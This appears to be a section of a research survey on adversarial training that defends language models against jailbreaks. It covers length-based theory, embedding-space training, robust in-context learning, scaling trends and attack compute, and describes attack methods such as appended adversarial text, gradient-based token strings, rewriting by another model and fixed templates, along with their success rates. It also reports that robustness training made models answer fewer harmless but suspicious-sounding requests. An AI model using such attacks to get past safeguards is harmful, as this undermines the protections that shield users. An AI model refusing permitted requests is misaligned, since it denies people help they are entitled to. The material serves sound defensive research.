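Appending more text can make a jailbreak stronger, but training against long additions takes a lot of compute. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked how long the additions in training have to be. Their theory concerns in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

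In the simplified task, a prompt contains N examples (x, y), where x is a list of d numbers and y = w·x for a hidden random w. A final query gives only x, and the model has to predict y. The adversary adds M more examples before the query and moves each added input by up to ε. The model has a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different tokens.

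Suppose the additions have length M_train in training and M_test in the attack, neither is much longer than N, and ε is of order √d. The squared error under attack is then at most of order

d + d²/N + N² · M_test² / M_train⁴

If the attack becomes four times as long, doubling the training length keeps the last term the same, so a training length of order √M is enough to maintain the bound for attacks of length M.

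The fourth power arises because adversarial training acts like a penalty on large weights. The penalty grows with M_train², so once it dominates, the weights shrink in proportion to 1/M_train². The squared damage from an attack is proportional to M_test² times the square of the weights, and therefore to M_test²/M_train⁴.

The bound gives little information about whether the model remains useful. A model that always outputs zero is immune to this adversary, and its error is only a quarter of the smallest value the full bound can take. Fu and colleagues also analyse training on an upper bound on the loss, because the loss itself is too hard to handle.

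They tested the prediction on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, adding 5 to 50 tokens to prompts in training and 5 to 120 tokens in attacks. When training and testing used the same attack, its success rate rose with √M_test/M_train, with a correlation above 0.7 for every model. Training with 20 tokens reduced success rates by at least 30% at all attack lengths. It took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50 tokens.

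The correlation is stronger evidence for the general trend than for the square root, since many other formulas also rise with attack length and fall with training length. The correlation was often weak for attacks not used in training, in some cases because those attacks almost never succeeded. Against an attack that rewrites the whole prompt, training with 20-token additions reduced the success rate on Vicuna-7B from 84% to 42%, but training with longer additions did not reduce it further.

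### Perturbing numbers instead of words

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Continuous adversarial training perturbs the embeddings, so it can use the fast gradient attacks developed for images. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the first theoretical explanation of why this training also protects against changes to the text. They add an embedding step to the linear-attention model and prove a bound on the error under attacks on the original inputs. The bound falls as the perturbations in training grow.

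This conclusion assumes the embedding is fixed, but training can change it. If training stretched the embedding in proportion to the perturbations, the bound would not improve.

The method took between 6 and 16 minutes per model, while Fu and colleagues needed hours for text-based training of similar models. The table shows the success rate of one attack that appends text, and how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

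| Model | Attack success before training | Attack success after | Answers preferred before | Answers preferred after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 91.1% | 77.1% |

Mistral-7B became the most resistant of the four models but lost most of its usefulness. Fu and Wang tried to reduce this loss of usefulness by penalizing embeddings that stretch some directions much more than others, as their bound suggests. The penalty raised Vicuna's preference rate to 65.1% and its attack success rate slightly, to 16.4%, but it lowered a Llama 3 model's preference rate from 45.7% to 29.7%.

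### The Gaussian data gap inside a prompt

In-context learning has a direct counterpart to the data gap of Schmidt and colleagues. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) considers a model that sees unaltered examples of two Gaussian classes in its prompt and then classifies a query that an adversary has perturbed. To come within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error, the model needs one example for standard prediction and on the order of √d examples for robust prediction.

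Training on many related tasks can teach a model to use the examples in its prompt robustly. The tasks share the same centre and noise, rotated differently for each task. After adversarial training on T tasks, a deep enough linear-attention model with N examples in its prompt comes within about 1/√T + 1/N of the lowest robust error, even on new tasks. A model with standard training generally does not reach this minimum, even with unlimited tasks and examples.

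The two kinds of training lead to different weights. The most accurate classifier divides the signal in each direction by the variance of the noise, while the most robust one first adds a constant τ to the variance. A direction with signal 0.1 and variance 0.01 gets a weight of 10 in the accurate classifier, but only about 0.1 in the robust one if τ is 1, because an adversary can easily cancel such a weak signal. Adversarial training teaches the model to add τ to the variance in every new task.

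Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on two-class image tasks whose classes were absent from training. On Caltech-256, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% but lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. These results concern images and numerical inputs, so it remains open whether robustness to adversarial prompts transfers between tasks in the same way.

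### More varied training prompts

Hu and colleagues attribute much of the weakness of adversarially trained chat models to a lack of varied data, citing Schmidt and colleagues' result that robust learning can require more examples than standard learning. Hu and colleagues took 100 harmful behaviours from a standard training set, used a second language model to generate varied prompts for each, and ran continuous adversarial training on those prompts.

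On a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using 16 prompts per behaviour instead of one reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 54% to 22%. With 16 prompts that rarely worked even on the undefended model, the success rate was 61%, which was worse than with a single effective prompt.

The team also counted how many of 100 test behaviours at least one of five attacks could elicit. Continuous adversarial training on the original data left this share at 88%, and training on the varied prompts reduced it to 36%. The model trained on the original data still refused every unaltered request, even when the testers repeated them. This resembles the gap between standard and robust accuracy in image classification. But the experiment does not show whether the model needed more examples or the right kinds of prompts. The strongest attack also used the same kind of generator as the training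 data, which probably favours the method.

Robustness again made the model less helpful. The share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests it answered fell from 66% to 46%, about the same as with continuous adversarial training on the original data.

### Model size and adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how robustness changes with model size and compute, using models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. The tasks were mostly classification, such as detecting spam, where appended text leaves the correct label unchanged. These tasks fit the original-label definition of robust error.

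Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and size made no difference in a task that compares the lengths of two words.

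Adversarial training helped much more consistently. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples, and after five rounds the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved. Five rounds produce only 1,000 attacked examples, while the classifiers were trained on 20,000 ordinary ones. For pretrained models and this kind of attack, a large gain in robustness therefore took little additional data.

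Larger models needed fewer training rounds to reach a given robustness, but more compute overall, because each round uses more. Their robustness also transferred better. After training on adversarial text appended at the end, large models mostly resisted text inserted nine tenths of the way through, but no model reliably resisted text placed at the start.

Howe and colleagues then compared how much compute attackers and defenders needed. When a defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, an attacker could maintain a 2% success rate with less than twice the previous compute per attack. For example, if each doubling forced the attacker to use 1.5 times as much compute, ten doublings would multiply the defender's compute by 1,024 and the attacker's by only 58. However, the defender uses this compute once, during training, while the attacker uses it for every input.

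The attacker's advantage was smaller for larger models. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This prediction extrapolates from one training method, and Howe and colleagues note that continuous methods, which need less compute, might already improve the defender's position.

### The compute an attack needs

An attack's success rate after a fixed number of attempts does not reflect how much computation each attempt takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the average computation an attack uses before it succeeds on half of a set of 200 harmful requests, with at most ten steps per request. It compares four stages in the training of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The figures are in trillions of operations.

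| Stage | Gradient-based attack | Rewriting by another model | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| After training on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| After reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 |

The model was hardest to attack after the second stage and became easier to attack with each later stage. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few adversarial prompts and that rewards for correct answers can weaken refusals.

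Reinforcement learning aimed at safety also had mixed effects on Qwen3-4B. It raised the compute needed for rewriting from 31 to 45 trillion operations. But the gradient-based attack, which had not reached 50% against the original model, reached it against the safety-trained model with 189 trillion operations. The safety training used natural-language prompts, while this attack produces unnatural strings of tokens.

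The gradient-based attack took 20 times as much compute on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter one, while templates took only 2.8 times as much. Most of the 20-fold increase comes from model size rather than better resistance, because each step of the gradient-based attack takes about 15 times as much compute on a model 15 times as large. The absolute amounts of compute are also small. A full run of the gradient-based attack took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics card, or 1 to 3 minutes per request.

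None of the three attacks adapted to the defence, so an attacker who did adapt might need less compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks broke 12 recent defences, most with success rates above 90%. The original tests of those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.
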